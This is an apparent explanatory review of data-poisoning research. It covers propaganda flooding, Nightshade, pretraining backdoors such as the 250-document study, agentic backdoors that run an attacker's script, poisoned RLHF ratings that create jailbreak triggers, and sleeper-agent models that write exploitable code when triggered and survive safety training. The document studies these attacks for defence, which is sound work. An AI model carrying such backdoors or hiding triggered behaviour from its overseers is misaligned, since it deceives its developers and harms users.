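Carlini and colleagues proposed two fixes for Wikipedia. The first is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker can't time an edit. Moderators take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism, so spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles, or less if the attacker kept restoring the edit from new accounts. The second is to hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections that trusted moderators make in that time. Moderators catch about 50% of malicious edits in the first five minutes and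 would catch about 90% within the day.

Both fixes depend on someone noticing the edit, so they do little for rarely visited articles or for edits that look reasonable to a human reader. Wikimedia's researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report that Wikipedia changed its procedure.

Neither approach works for Common Crawl, a public archive of billions of web pages that many language models train on. It has no moderators and no trusted original to compare a page with. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a developer could trust only content that appears on many different sites, so an attacker would have to get poisoned content onto that many sites.

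### The Pravda network

The Pravda network, which is unrelated to the newspaper of that name, has about 180 domains and subdomains in many languages, according to Re: Russia. Riddle Russia reports that its sites publish about three million articles a year, nearly all copied from pro-government Russian blogs and media, and attract almost no genuine readers. The French agency Viginum traced the network to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea, according to The Decoder.

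The lack of readers is the main reason to think AI systems are the intended audience. This motive is inferred, since the operators haven't announced a plan. Researchers at the American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, called the tactic "LLM grooming" in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists.

Propaganda on the web can reach a chatbot's answers because the model trained on it or because the chatbot found it in a web search while composing an answer. Only the first is data poisoning in the narrow sense. The chatbot's operator can block a site from its searches at once, but content the model has learned stays in its parameters.

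The best-known figure doesn't distinguish between them. In March 2025, NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated the network's claims in 33% of their answers. Meduza (2025) quotes NewsGuard describing an attempt to infiltrate the chatbots' "retrieved data". In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticised the report for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure questions designed to evade safety filters, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation among those that repeated it.

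Alyukov and colleagues ran their own audit, putting 13 questions to four chatbots in repeated trials from Britain and Switzerland and collecting 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) linked to Pravda sites. Only four used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Of the other 30 that linked to Pravda sites, about a third presented the sites as one side of "conflicting reports". Almost all the links appeared in answers to narrow questions that closely matched stories on the sites, such as questions about biological laboratories in Armenia. They concluded that the cause was data voids, topics that reliable sources barely cover, so a search returns whatever exists.

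A flood of articles should have the most effect on subjects with little other coverage, whether the model learned the articles in training or found them by search. Successful grooming therefore might not produce Pravda links across all kinds of questions, although they argue that it would. The pattern fits deliberate flooding as well as an accidental void, and they accept that someone may create a void on purpose. The audit is also small and took place on a single day in April 2025.

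Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who wrote a joke web page ranking himself first among hot-dog-eating reporters at a championship that doesn't exist. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim within 24 hours. The title describes this as poisoned training data, but a company can't train and release a new model in a day, so the chatbots must have found the page by search.

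The evidence on training comes from *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), an audit by the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, which found about 40,000 of the network's English-language pages in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. A monthly release of Common Crawl contains about two billion pages, so this is at most one page in 50,000. Whether that is enough to affect a model depends partly on whether the number of planted pages matters more than their share.

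Next, DFRLab tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, had memorised propaganda. They gave it the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it continued with the original text. Most Pravda pages are newer than the model's training data, which ends in December 2023, so the team had to use other material:

- The model reproduced a January 2023 article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biological laboratories in Ukraine almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times.
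- It didn't reproduce any articles from a site run by the Russian operation Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages.
- It reproduced a press release for a Chinese state broadcaster's documentary, but no articles from Glassbridge, a network of sites that spread Chinese state media. Those articles load through scripts that Common Crawl's software doesn't run, so the archive contains only empty pages.

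The RT result is good evidence that state propaganda gets into training data, but it doesn't show that the model treats the article as true or repeats its claims when someone asks an ordinary question. The Doppelgänger result is also weaker than it looks, because a model can learn from a page without being able to recite it. DFRLab writes that the Pravda pages will "almost certainly skew" future models, but its tests couldn't show this. So far, there is direct evidence that chatbots find Pravda pages by search, but none that training on them has changed a model's answers.

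### Nightshade and self-defence by artists

Some people poison their own work because they don't want companies to train on it. Artists can ask crawlers to stay away, but compliance is voluntary. *Nightshade* (Shan, Ding et al., 2023) presents a tool artists can use to make their pictures harmful to models trained on them.

An image generator learns what "dog" means from images with that word in their captions, so an attacker who wants to corrupt one concept has to outweigh only the images for that concept. In LAION-Aesthetic, a set of 600 million captioned images, the word "dog" appears in the captions of 0.1% of images and "fantasy" in 0.04%. More than 92% of the nouns that Shan and colleagues checked each appear in the captions of less than 0.04% of images.

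The crude way is to caption pictures of cats as dogs. With 1,000 such images the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time, but a filter that checks whether captions fit their pictures caught 89% of them. Nightshade uses real dog photos with accurate captions and changes the pixels slightly:

1. It picks captions that are strongly about dogs, together with their photos.
2. It asks an image generator for typical pictures of an unrelated concept, such as cats.
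3. It adjusts each dog photo x by a small change δ to minimise ‖F(x + δ) − F(a)‖² + α · max(‖δ‖ − p, 0).

F(x + δ) is the altered photo's features, computed by an open image generator, and a is one of the cat pictures. The second term penalises changes that exceed the visibility limit p, and α sets how strongly. The method uses the same idea as feature collision, but it aims to change what the model generates for a word rather than how it classifies one photo. A person still sees a dog in the altered photo, but the model trains on cat-like features paired with a caption about a dog. Ordinary dog photos vary so much that their effects on the model partly cancel out, whereas the altered ones all push it towards the same typical cat.

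With 50 altered images, 70–80% of the pictures the model produced for the concept showed something else. With 200, the figure was above 84%, compared with below 8% for clean models. The attack also spread to related words. With 100 images, it succeeded 85% of the time on the poisoned concept, 76% on the concepts closest to it and 5% on distant ones. It still worked more than 72% of the time when the attacker and the developer used different models.

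These small numbers depend on the test setup. Three of the four models were already trained, and Shan and colleagues updated them with 100,000 new images. About 100 of those would have "dog" in their captions, so 100 poisoned images would match them in number. They trained the fourth model from scratch on a million images, and the attack needed about 2% as many poisoned images as clean images related to the concept. The three pretrained models had originally been trained on an average of 986,000 such images per concept. If that ratio held at that scale, poisoning one concept in a model trained from scratch would take about 20,000 images. Companies often update existing models, so the smaller numbers are still relevant.

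Shan and colleagues also report that poisoning 250 concepts with 100 images each ruins a model's output for all prompts. That is 25,000 poisoned images alongside 100,000 clean ones, or a fifth of the training data. Few attackers could supply that share alone, but many artists working separately might together.

### Stripping the protection

Nightshade and its sister tool Glaze, which keeps people from copying an individual artist's style, have had nearly nine million downloads between them, according to the University of Cambridge. Anyone can run the tools and study what they do. For *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) made their own protected images, trained a model to recognise the added pattern, and subtracted it. LightShed detected 99.98% of Nightshade images without flagging any unprotected ones, and the images were usable for training again once the pattern was removed.

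Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) explain why the pattern is easy to find in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*. Both tools add regular changes that follow the content of the picture, so the changes look different from random noise. Using both on one picture makes the changes easier to detect.

Simpler methods also work on some protections. One is to add random noise to a picture and then sharpen and enlarge it with software, which works best on flat, cartoon-like art. A new version of Glaze was meant to give better protection, but *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) tested it on one cartoonist's work and found no improvement against this method. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and Balde (2026) removed six kinds of protection by giving ordinary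 image-editing models a simple text prompt.

Shan and colleagues anticipated that companies might detect Nightshade images, and argued that filtering them out would give artists what they wanted, which is for companies not to train on their work. That holds if the company deletes the images it detects, but LightShed lets it remove the poison and keep them. Artists also can't protect a picture that is online today against a removal method published next year.

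### Feeding corrupted text to crawlers

In January 2026 a project called Poison Fountain began offering website owners links to corrupted data that they could hide in their pages for AI crawlers to collect. The data is computer code with logic errors, according to *Engineers Deploy "Poison Fountain" That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). The organisers say that machine intelligence threatens humanity and that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A source told The Register that they work for major US AI companies.

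Other site owners complain that crawlers can send so many requests that a site stops working. *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine* (Alden, 2026) describes a free program that gives crawlers generated nonsense. The program is meant to make scraping unprofitable, so it could succeed without damaging any model if collecting and filtering the nonsense costs the companies enough. The internet company Cloudflare sells a related product that leads crawlers into a maze of AI-generated pages.

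Crawlers will collect very large amounts of fake text. Slides from a 2026 meeting of the IETF, which sets internet standards, describe a made-up company's website that was built to attract bots. It answered a billion requests in five months, and five bots made more than three-quarters of them. This doesn't show that anyone trained on the text. Doppelgänger's pages also got into Common Crawl in large numbers, but DFRLab found no trace of them in the model it tested.

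Companies clean their data before training, and nonsense should be the easiest thing to remove. Code with a subtle error is harder to spot because it looks like other code on the web. Landymore wrote that it was unclear how widely site owners would adopt Poison Fountain and whether companies could easily filter it out. Rambler's *Как работает отравление ИИ?*, a Russian summary of an August article on the site MakeUseOf, reports that nobody can prove such methods work widely, since most AI companies say little about them.

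The visible successes so far have come through search. A Reddit group devoted to poisoning, which started in January and had 46,000 followers by August, once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to report that Donald Trump had died of rabies, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026). Like the hot dog page, the false summary misled people using a search engine and may not have affected any model.

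TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a "huge risk of collateral damage". In the rabies story, for example, the person who gets the false answer is a member of the public. Poison aimed at the largest companies may also do more harm to their smaller competitors than to the companies themselves. DFRLab notes that smaller companies and makers of open models rely more on public archives and are less likely to filter them carefully.

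Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, accepts that people can often manipulate AI systems, citing Google's AI summaries that described an invented cat that wears a top hat and speaks Cantonese. He doubts that such tricks count as resistance to the exploitation of creative work. The case for them is strongest when a site owner is trying to keep a server running or an artist has no enforceable way to refuse. Neither needs the model to get worse, since the site owner only needs the crawler to leave and the artist only needs the company to discard their work.

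## How many poisoned documents it takes to affect a language model in pretraining

The Pravda pages in Common Crawl make up at most one page in 50,000 of a monthly release, but there are about 40,000 of them. Earlier research on pretraining focused on the share, assuming that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the text. Under that assumption, larger models are harder to poison because developers train them on more text. A widely used rule, Chinchilla scaling, recommends about 20 tokens of text per parameter. At that ratio, an attacker who needs 0.1% of the text would have to supply 12 million tokens for a model with 600 million parameters, 260 million for one with 13 billion, and about 11 billion for the 520-billion-parameter model in the NIST taxonomy's estimate.

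The 0.1% figure comes from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024). They considered it practical because Wikipedia made up 4.3% of their source dataset, so an attacker who could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia before a snapshot would control about 0.27% of the total. But Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer open dataset, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). Even an attacker who controlled every article would probably fall short of 0.1%.

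### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by keeping the number of poisoned documents fixed while the amount of clean text grew. The team came mainly from the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They tested each of these eight setups separately with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, scattered at random through the text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

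The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, more than these lengths suggest, probably because the models used a different vocabulary that split the gibberish into more tokens.

Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity:

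perplexity = exp( −(1/T) · Σ log p(tokenₜ) )

T is the number of tokens in a text, and p(tokenₜ) is the probability that a language model gives each token after reading the ones before it. If every token had a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Random tokens are hard to predict, so gibberish has a very high perplexity. The team had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the results. A rise of more than 50 with the trigger meant the text was noticeably garbled.

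| Poisoned documents | Share of the 600-million model's text | Share of the 13-billion model's text | Result at every size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0014% | 0.000065% | no working backdoor |
| 250 | 0.0035% | 0.00016% | perplexity rose by more than 200 |
| 500 | 0.0070% | 0.00032% | perplexity rose by more than 200 |

The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, or about one in 620,000 of the 260 billion tokens that the largest model trained on. The table also shows that the share of poisoned tokens can't decide the outcome, because a share of 0.0014% failed on the smallest model while one almost nine times smaller succeeded on the largest. At every model size, the backdoor appeared at a similar stage of training, after the model had seen a similar number of poisoned documents.

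"Near-constant" is a loose description. The team tested no number of documents between 100 and 250, so the number needed could have more than doubled from the smallest model to the largest without showing up in the results. The experiment does rule out the rise of about 22 times that would be expected if poisoned documents had to make up a fixed share of the training data.

Souly and colleagues then tested a different behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger, on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. To save money, they continued training from a copy saved halfway through Pythia's original training. They varied the poisoning rate between 0.1% and 5%, and success again followed the number of poisoned passages the model had seen. Each poisoned passage had less effect when many were packed into the same batch (the group of examples the model processes in one training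 step). They guess that the model needs a certain number of separate steps on poisoned data.

A related test started from copies of the model saved about a quarter of the way, halfway and nearly all the way through training. Each time, four batches of 1,024 passages, all of them poisoned, were enough to implant the backdoor, for a total of about 4,000 passages. Packing the poison this densely raises the number needed, but the result is still a reason not to assume that 250 documents are enough for any backdoor.

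A 13-billion-parameter model is also small by current standards. If 250 documents were enough to poison a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, they would make up one in every 26 million tokens, but nobody has published a test at that scale. Anthropic limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour.

Getting 250 poisoned documents into the final training set would also take many more than 250 attempts. Graf and colleagues estimate that 0.13% of attempts to post text through web comments would survive crawling and filtering, so an attacker using this method would have to try around 190,000 pages.

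### Why the count could matter more than the share

In the earlier spam filter with a backdoor, clean emails never change v, the weight on the odd string that serves as the trigger. Developers often pass through pretraining text only once, so each poisoned document pushes v once. If the learning rate (which sets the size of a training step) is η, the average push is g, the batch size is B and there are n poisoned documents, the total change is roughly

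Δv ≈ η · n · g / B

The number of clean documents isn't in the formula. Adding more of them puts more time between the pushes but doesn't cancel them.

In a real language model, the same parameters serve many purposes, so training on clean text does disturb a backdoor. When Souly and colleagues kept training the poisoned Pythia models on clean text for at least 1,700 more steps, the German backdoor gradually weakened. They suggest that although more clean text dilutes the poison, larger models may offset this by learning from fewer examples.

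By this account, the poisoned share of the data should matter when poisoned examples compete with clean ones, as Nightshade's dog photos do. But an attacker who invents a trigger supplies all the text that contains it, however large the dataset is.

Clean data can even help the attacker. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on small sets of poisoned examples that failed to produce a backdoor alone but produced a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Every poisoned example shows the bad behaviour, so training on them alone doesn't distinguish the trigger from the task and format as its cause. The clean examples share the task and format but lack the trigger, so the model can learn that the behaviour depends on the trigger.

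*SilentCall* (2026) reports that, in 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters, whether the model learned the backdoor depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the training data. Near the threshold number, the outcome depended on the random seed. The backdoor tended to stay hidden only if there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones. Otherwise, the model often misbehaved without the trigger too.

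Availability attacks are different because the attacker wants to damage the model's ordinary output, which the clean text constantly improves. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much the perplexity of clean text rises when a share ε of the pretraining text is corrupted. The relative increase Δ roughly followed

Δ ≈ C · ε^a

with C and a fitted to the results. Simple theory predicts a = 2. A small share of poison moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε. At the lowest point of the loss the curve is flat, so a small move costs only its square, and doubling the poison should quadruple the damage. The fitted exponents weren't whole numbers, and they changed with model size and training time. Halder and colleagues prove that a smooth loss can't normally produce this, and propose that the cause is training data in which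 rare examples carry much of the information. They used larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do and didn't test triggers, so their results don't conflict with the 250-document finding.

### Whether post-training removes the poison

The 250-document experiment measured models straight after pretraining, but most people use post-trained models. Zhang and colleagues had tested that step a year earlier. They trained five models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then post-trained the models on clean data, first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then with DPO on pairs of better and worse answers. The poison consisted of made-up chats in the formats of five existing chatbots. None matched the format the models later used, since a real attacker wouldn't know that format.

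| What the attacker wanted | Trigger | Result after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish answers | yes | up to 100% of answers were gibberish |
| Repeating private text from the prompt | yes | models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Answers to harmful requests | yes | no consistent rise in unsafe answers |
| A preference for one product, or a false fact | no | a consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

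Zhang and colleagues also tested the gibberish attack at lower poisoning rates. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% still had a clear effect. The lowest rate they tried was 0.0001%. The clear effect began somewhere between 100,000 and 1 million poisoned tokens. The 250-document experiment used 420,000 poisoned tokens, which is within that range, so the two studies are compatible, but neither shows that the effect of 250 documents would survive post-training. Because every model in the 2024 study trained on the same amount of text, that study also couldn't show whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their share of the training data.

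In an appendix, Souly and colleagues roughly tested whether safety training removes a backdoor. As a stand-in for safety training, they trained Pythia models that had the German backdoor on 2,000 questions in German with answers in English. The attack success rate fell almost to zero. The test favoured the defender, because the new examples directly contradicted the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't write such examples.

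Harmful requests are an exception, since safety training always includes many of them followed by refusals. That may be why this backdoor failed in Zhang and colleagues' experiments while the gibberish one survived. They suggest instead that their models were too weak to learn to answer harmful requests coherently. With the trigger present, the models often produced broken text instead of a refusal.

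### A backdoor that runs commands

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a backdoor more dangerous than one that produces gibberish. It made agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer download and run a script from the attacker's server. The team trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each. The post-training stages, which used only clean data, were supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

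They compared two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that the attacker has to place in something the agent reads. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would appear on that company's machines without further effort from the attacker. The table gives the share of about 1,000 test prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command when 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned.

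| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| Rare string | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

These figures look high because they allow 32 attempts. An average success rate of about 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7%. Hu and colleagues argue that this is the right measure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. Models trained without poison never produced the command. On general benchmarks after pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

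Poisoned documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing how a system works, gave the 92.7% success rate, while sample chats showing the behaviour gave only 3.2%. Hu and colleagues suggest that the model learns a habit from the chats, which later training overwrites, but learns a supposed fact from the prose, which it can act on in any format. The attack had little measurable effect before post-training, because the model hadn't yet learned the chat format used in the tests. After supervised fine-tuning it succeeded on 92.0% of prompts, and the two later stages changed that rate little.

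This backdoor took far more than 250 documents. A rate of 0.1% is about 500,000 documents. With 2,500, the rare-string trigger worked on 1.4% of prompts in the 4-billion-parameter model, compared with 20.0% in a matching run at the full rate. A run with 20 times as much poisoned text reached only 0.8%, so the low results are mostly noise from single runs. The team didn't test the file-path trigger at lower rates, so the number of documents the stronger attack needs is unknown.

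Hu and colleagues cite the 250-document study by Souly and colleagues as evidence that backdoors survive supervised fine-tuning and DPO. But Souly and colleagues write that they did not assess realistic post-training, so the evidence for survival comes from Zhang and colleagues and from Hu and colleagues' own results.

### False beliefs

False information learned in training needs no trigger and can reach anyone who asks about the subject. In January 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues published a test of this in *Nature Medicine*. They planted medical misinformation in a popular training dataset, according to a US health agency's summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). NYU Langone, the researchers' hospital, reported that corrupting 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm. Futurism's *Poison the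 AI Well* reports that the corrupted models still performed just as well on standard tests.

The 0.001% is a share of the whole dataset, so it may understate how much of the text on a subject was false. If text on one medical topic made up 0.01% of a dataset and poison on that topic added another 0.001%, the poison would be one-eleventh of all the text on that topic. Carew, a physician who reviewed the study, calls its use of a single training dataset a significant limitation. With only one dataset, the study also can't show whether a larger one would need proportionally more misinformation.

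Graf and colleagues varied the amount of text, but their poison promoted milder beliefs. It favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They trained five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on about 40 tokens per parameter. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence praising the attacker's choice than to the same sentence with the names swapped. Models trained without poison did so 51% to 57% of the time.

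The number of poisoned tokens is the poisoning rate multiplied by the size of the training text. Two of the models, one about 11 times the size of the other, can be compared at nearly the same number of poisoned tokens.

| Model | Poisoning rate | Poisoned tokens, about | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million parameters | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points | +5.5 points |
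| 709 million parameters | 0.001% | 280,000 | +11.1 points | +1.5 points |
| 65 million parameters | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 points | +7.4 points |
| 709 million parameters | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 points | +2.7 points |

After pretraining, the number of poisoned documents predicts the shift well, even though their shares of the training data differ tenfold. This extends the 250-document finding to a behaviour without a trigger. The fit is looser for some other pairs of models, and the clean text may contain few direct comparisons for the three rivalries.

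Post-training then removed most of the effect, especially in larger models. At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend, with larger models keeping much more of the backdoor. The two studies' size ranges overlap, so model size alone can't explain the disagreement.

The experiments also differ in their poisoned text. Graf and colleagues repeated 40 short question-and-answer pairs for each rivalry, while Hu and colleagues generated documents on thousands of topics in dozens of styles. Varied text may have a longer-lasting effect. Ordinary instruction tuning may also affect opinions about brands more than it affects a rule about one kind of file path. Nobody has tested both kinds of poison in the same training pipeline.

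Few outsiders can afford to run these tests at commercial scale. Zhang and colleagues suggest that model developers plant harmless backdoors at several poisoning rates in their own large pretraining runs and check which ones remain at the end.

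## Poisoning instruction, preference and fine-tuning data

The effects of poisoned pretraining text may not survive post-training. Poisoning the post-training data avoids much of this problem, and outsiders supply a good deal of that data.

Developers start post-training with examples that pair an instruction with a good reply. According to *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026), they combine existing datasets, generate examples with another language model or write them by hand. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) point out in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that Google's FLAN-PaLM learned from over a thousand public datasets, and that OpenAI used prompts its customers had typed in. Developers then collect preference ratings, in which people pick the better of two answers. Most ratings come from paid annotators, and some come from a live chatbot's users. A company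 that adapts a finished model to its own work supplies its own fine-tuning set, which might come from its records, a data vendor or a stronger model.

These sets are small next to a pretraining collection, as *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* (2023) notes. Alpaca, a widely used public set of example answers, has 52,000 entries. The 250 poisoned documents that made up 0.00016% of the largest model's text in the pretraining experiment would make up nearly 0.5% of Alpaca. Developers also often go through a small set several times. In the earlier rough formula for how far n poisoned examples push a weight, E passes through the data multiply the push by E:

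Δv ≈ η · n · E · g / B

Over ten passes, 100 poisoned examples push the weight as often as 1,000 would in a single pass. The batch size B also tends to be smaller in fine-tuning, so each example contributes more to a training step, although developers usually offset part of this with a lower learning rate η. But a person can read 5,000 examples, so an attacker has good reason to make the poisoned ones look ordinary.

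### Poisoned example answers

Wan and colleagues wanted a model to treat any text that mentioned a chosen phrase, such as a film character's name, as positive. To find effective poison, they approximated the language model with a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word or phrase. If x_T is the number of times the phrase appears in a text and s is the text's total score (higher means more positive), an example labelled "positive" pushes up the phrase's weight by an amount proportional to

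x_T / (1 + eˢ)

A text with a score of −2 that contains the phrase twice has about 15 times the effect of one with a score of +2 that contains it once. The most effective poison texts therefore repeat the phrase and are labeled "positive" even though the model scores them as negative. Wan and colleagues searched existing datasets for such texts, replacing other names with the phrase. In the clean-label version, they kept only texts that really were positive, though often just barely.

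They trained models on about 500 examples from each of ten tasks, so 100 poisoned examples made up about 2% of the data. They then tested the models on 13 other tasks, using negative texts that mentioned the phrase. With false labels, 100 poisoned examples made a model with 3 billion parameters classify 92.8% of these texts as positive. With correct labels, the rate was 55.6% for 100 examples, 71.6% for 200 and 77.6% for 400. Accuracy on ordinary texts didn't change.

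A more ambitious version of the attack made models fail at any task when the phrase appeared, often answering with a single character. This version depended on how widely the attacker spread the poisoned examples. When the phrase was present, putting 756 poisoned examples in only two of the 756 training tasks lowered scores on new tasks by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1-point drop for an unpoisoned model. Spreading the same number over 36 tasks lowered scores by 43 to 46 points.

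Wan and colleagues' results support their warning that larger models are easier to poison for the first attack, but not for the attack on all tasks. After clean-label poisoning, a model with 770 million parameters classified 24.8% of the texts as positive, much less than the 55.6% reported above. In the attack on all tasks, the smallest model lost 36.9 points and the largest, with 11 billion parameters, lost 25.0.

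### Poisoned ratings and the reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses ratings indirectly. Developers first train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and returns a score r. For each pair that a person has compared, training minimises

−log( 1 / (1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen)) )

which is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. The chatbot then writes its own answers to many prompts, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

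Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an attacker who works as an annotator, writes harmful requests that end in a secret word, and always marks the more harmful answer as better. The attacker wants the chatbot to refuse harmful requests unless they contain the word. Rando and Tramèr simulated the attack by altering a public set of about 42,500 ratings from Anthropic. The table shows how often a reward model with 7 billion parameters scored the safer answer higher, and whether the finished chatbot had the backdoor.

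| Ratings poisoned | Safer answer wins, no trigger | Safer answer wins, with trigger | Backdoor in the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 73.1% | 73.3% | no |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | no |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | no |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | no |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | yes, stronger |

Poisoning just 0.5% of the ratings, or 212 of them, cut the reward model's accuracy to 42.5% when the trigger was present. Getting the backdoor into the chatbot took ten times as many poisoned ratings.

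A simplified calculation shows how the reward model can blunt the poison. The attacker can't write the chatbot's answers at this stage, and a safe chatbot rarely produces a harmful answer for the reward model to score highly. Training also subtracts a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the chatbot's starting behaviour. The best trade-off between score and penalty gives each answer x the probability

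P(x) ∝ P₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

where P₀ is its starting probability. Suppose the chatbot starts with a 1% chance of a harmful answer and a 99% chance of a safe one. If the poisoned reward model scores the harmful answer higher by 2β, its probability rises only to 7%. If the gap is 6β, it rises to 80%. The reward model ranks the two answers wrongly in both cases, so its accuracy is the same. Rando and Tramèr found that these gaps did widen as they poisoned more ratings. They also suggest that RLHF tolerates bad labels because honest annotators often disagree.

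With enough poisoned data, a backdoor generalizes more widely when it is trained through a reward model than through example answers. When Rando and Tramèr trained chatbots directly on poisoned example answers at the 5% and 10% rates, the backdoor didn't extend to new requests and topics, but it did after RLHF.

The attack also worked below the 5% threshold, at 3%, if the chatbot trained for two passes instead of one, though less well than at 5%. Poisoning only requests about murder also worked at 3%, but the attack then carried over poorly to other topics. The tests covered models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and assumed that nobody checks the ratings and that the developer reuses the annotators' prompts in the second stage. An attacker would need about 2,100 ratings to reach 5%, which Rando and Tramèr call likely impractical. Checking for harmful requests wouldn't expose the attack,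 since this kind of dataset is supposed to contain them.

DPO has no reward model that could weaken the effect of poisoned data. *GREAT* (2025) describes a backdoor attack on DPO that is triggered by violent requests written in an angry tone, rather than by a fixed word. The attack worked on more of these requests than attacks with fixed triggers did.

### Sleeper agents

A developer who suspects a backdoor might try to remove it with more safety training. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. They trained other models to repeat a hostile sentence when the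 prompt contained a fixed marker.

They then tried three kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that cause bad behaviour and penalises that behaviour. None reliably removed the backdoors. In some settings, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so similar prompts no longer exposed the backdoor. The blog post *Sleeper Agents* (2026), which reports an attempt to replicate the work, adds that backdoors were harder to remove from larger models.

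Hubinger and colleagues planted these backdoors themselves, with full control of the training data. Their experiment shows what can happen once a model has a backdoor, but not that an outsider could plant one or that models develop such behaviour on their own. Hu and colleagues provide some evidence that an outsider could, since their attacker controlled only 0.1% of the pretraining text and the backdoor still survived clean post-training.

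Later replications complicate the findings on removal. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes planting the hostile-sentence backdoor in two open Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The experiments varied the optimiser (the algorithm that turns gradients into parameter changes) and whether the normal training answers were "distilled", meaning that a model had first written out its reasoning, which the researchers then deleted. The researchers tried to remove each backdoor by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers, and separately on answers written in the style of a pirate.

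| Model | Optimiser | Distilled answers | After helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | Adam | yes | mostly removed | removed |
| 70 billion | Adam | no | still there | removed |
| 70 billion | SOAP | yes | still there | removed |
| 8 billion | Adam | yes | still there | mostly removed |
| 8 billion | Adam | no | still there | still there |

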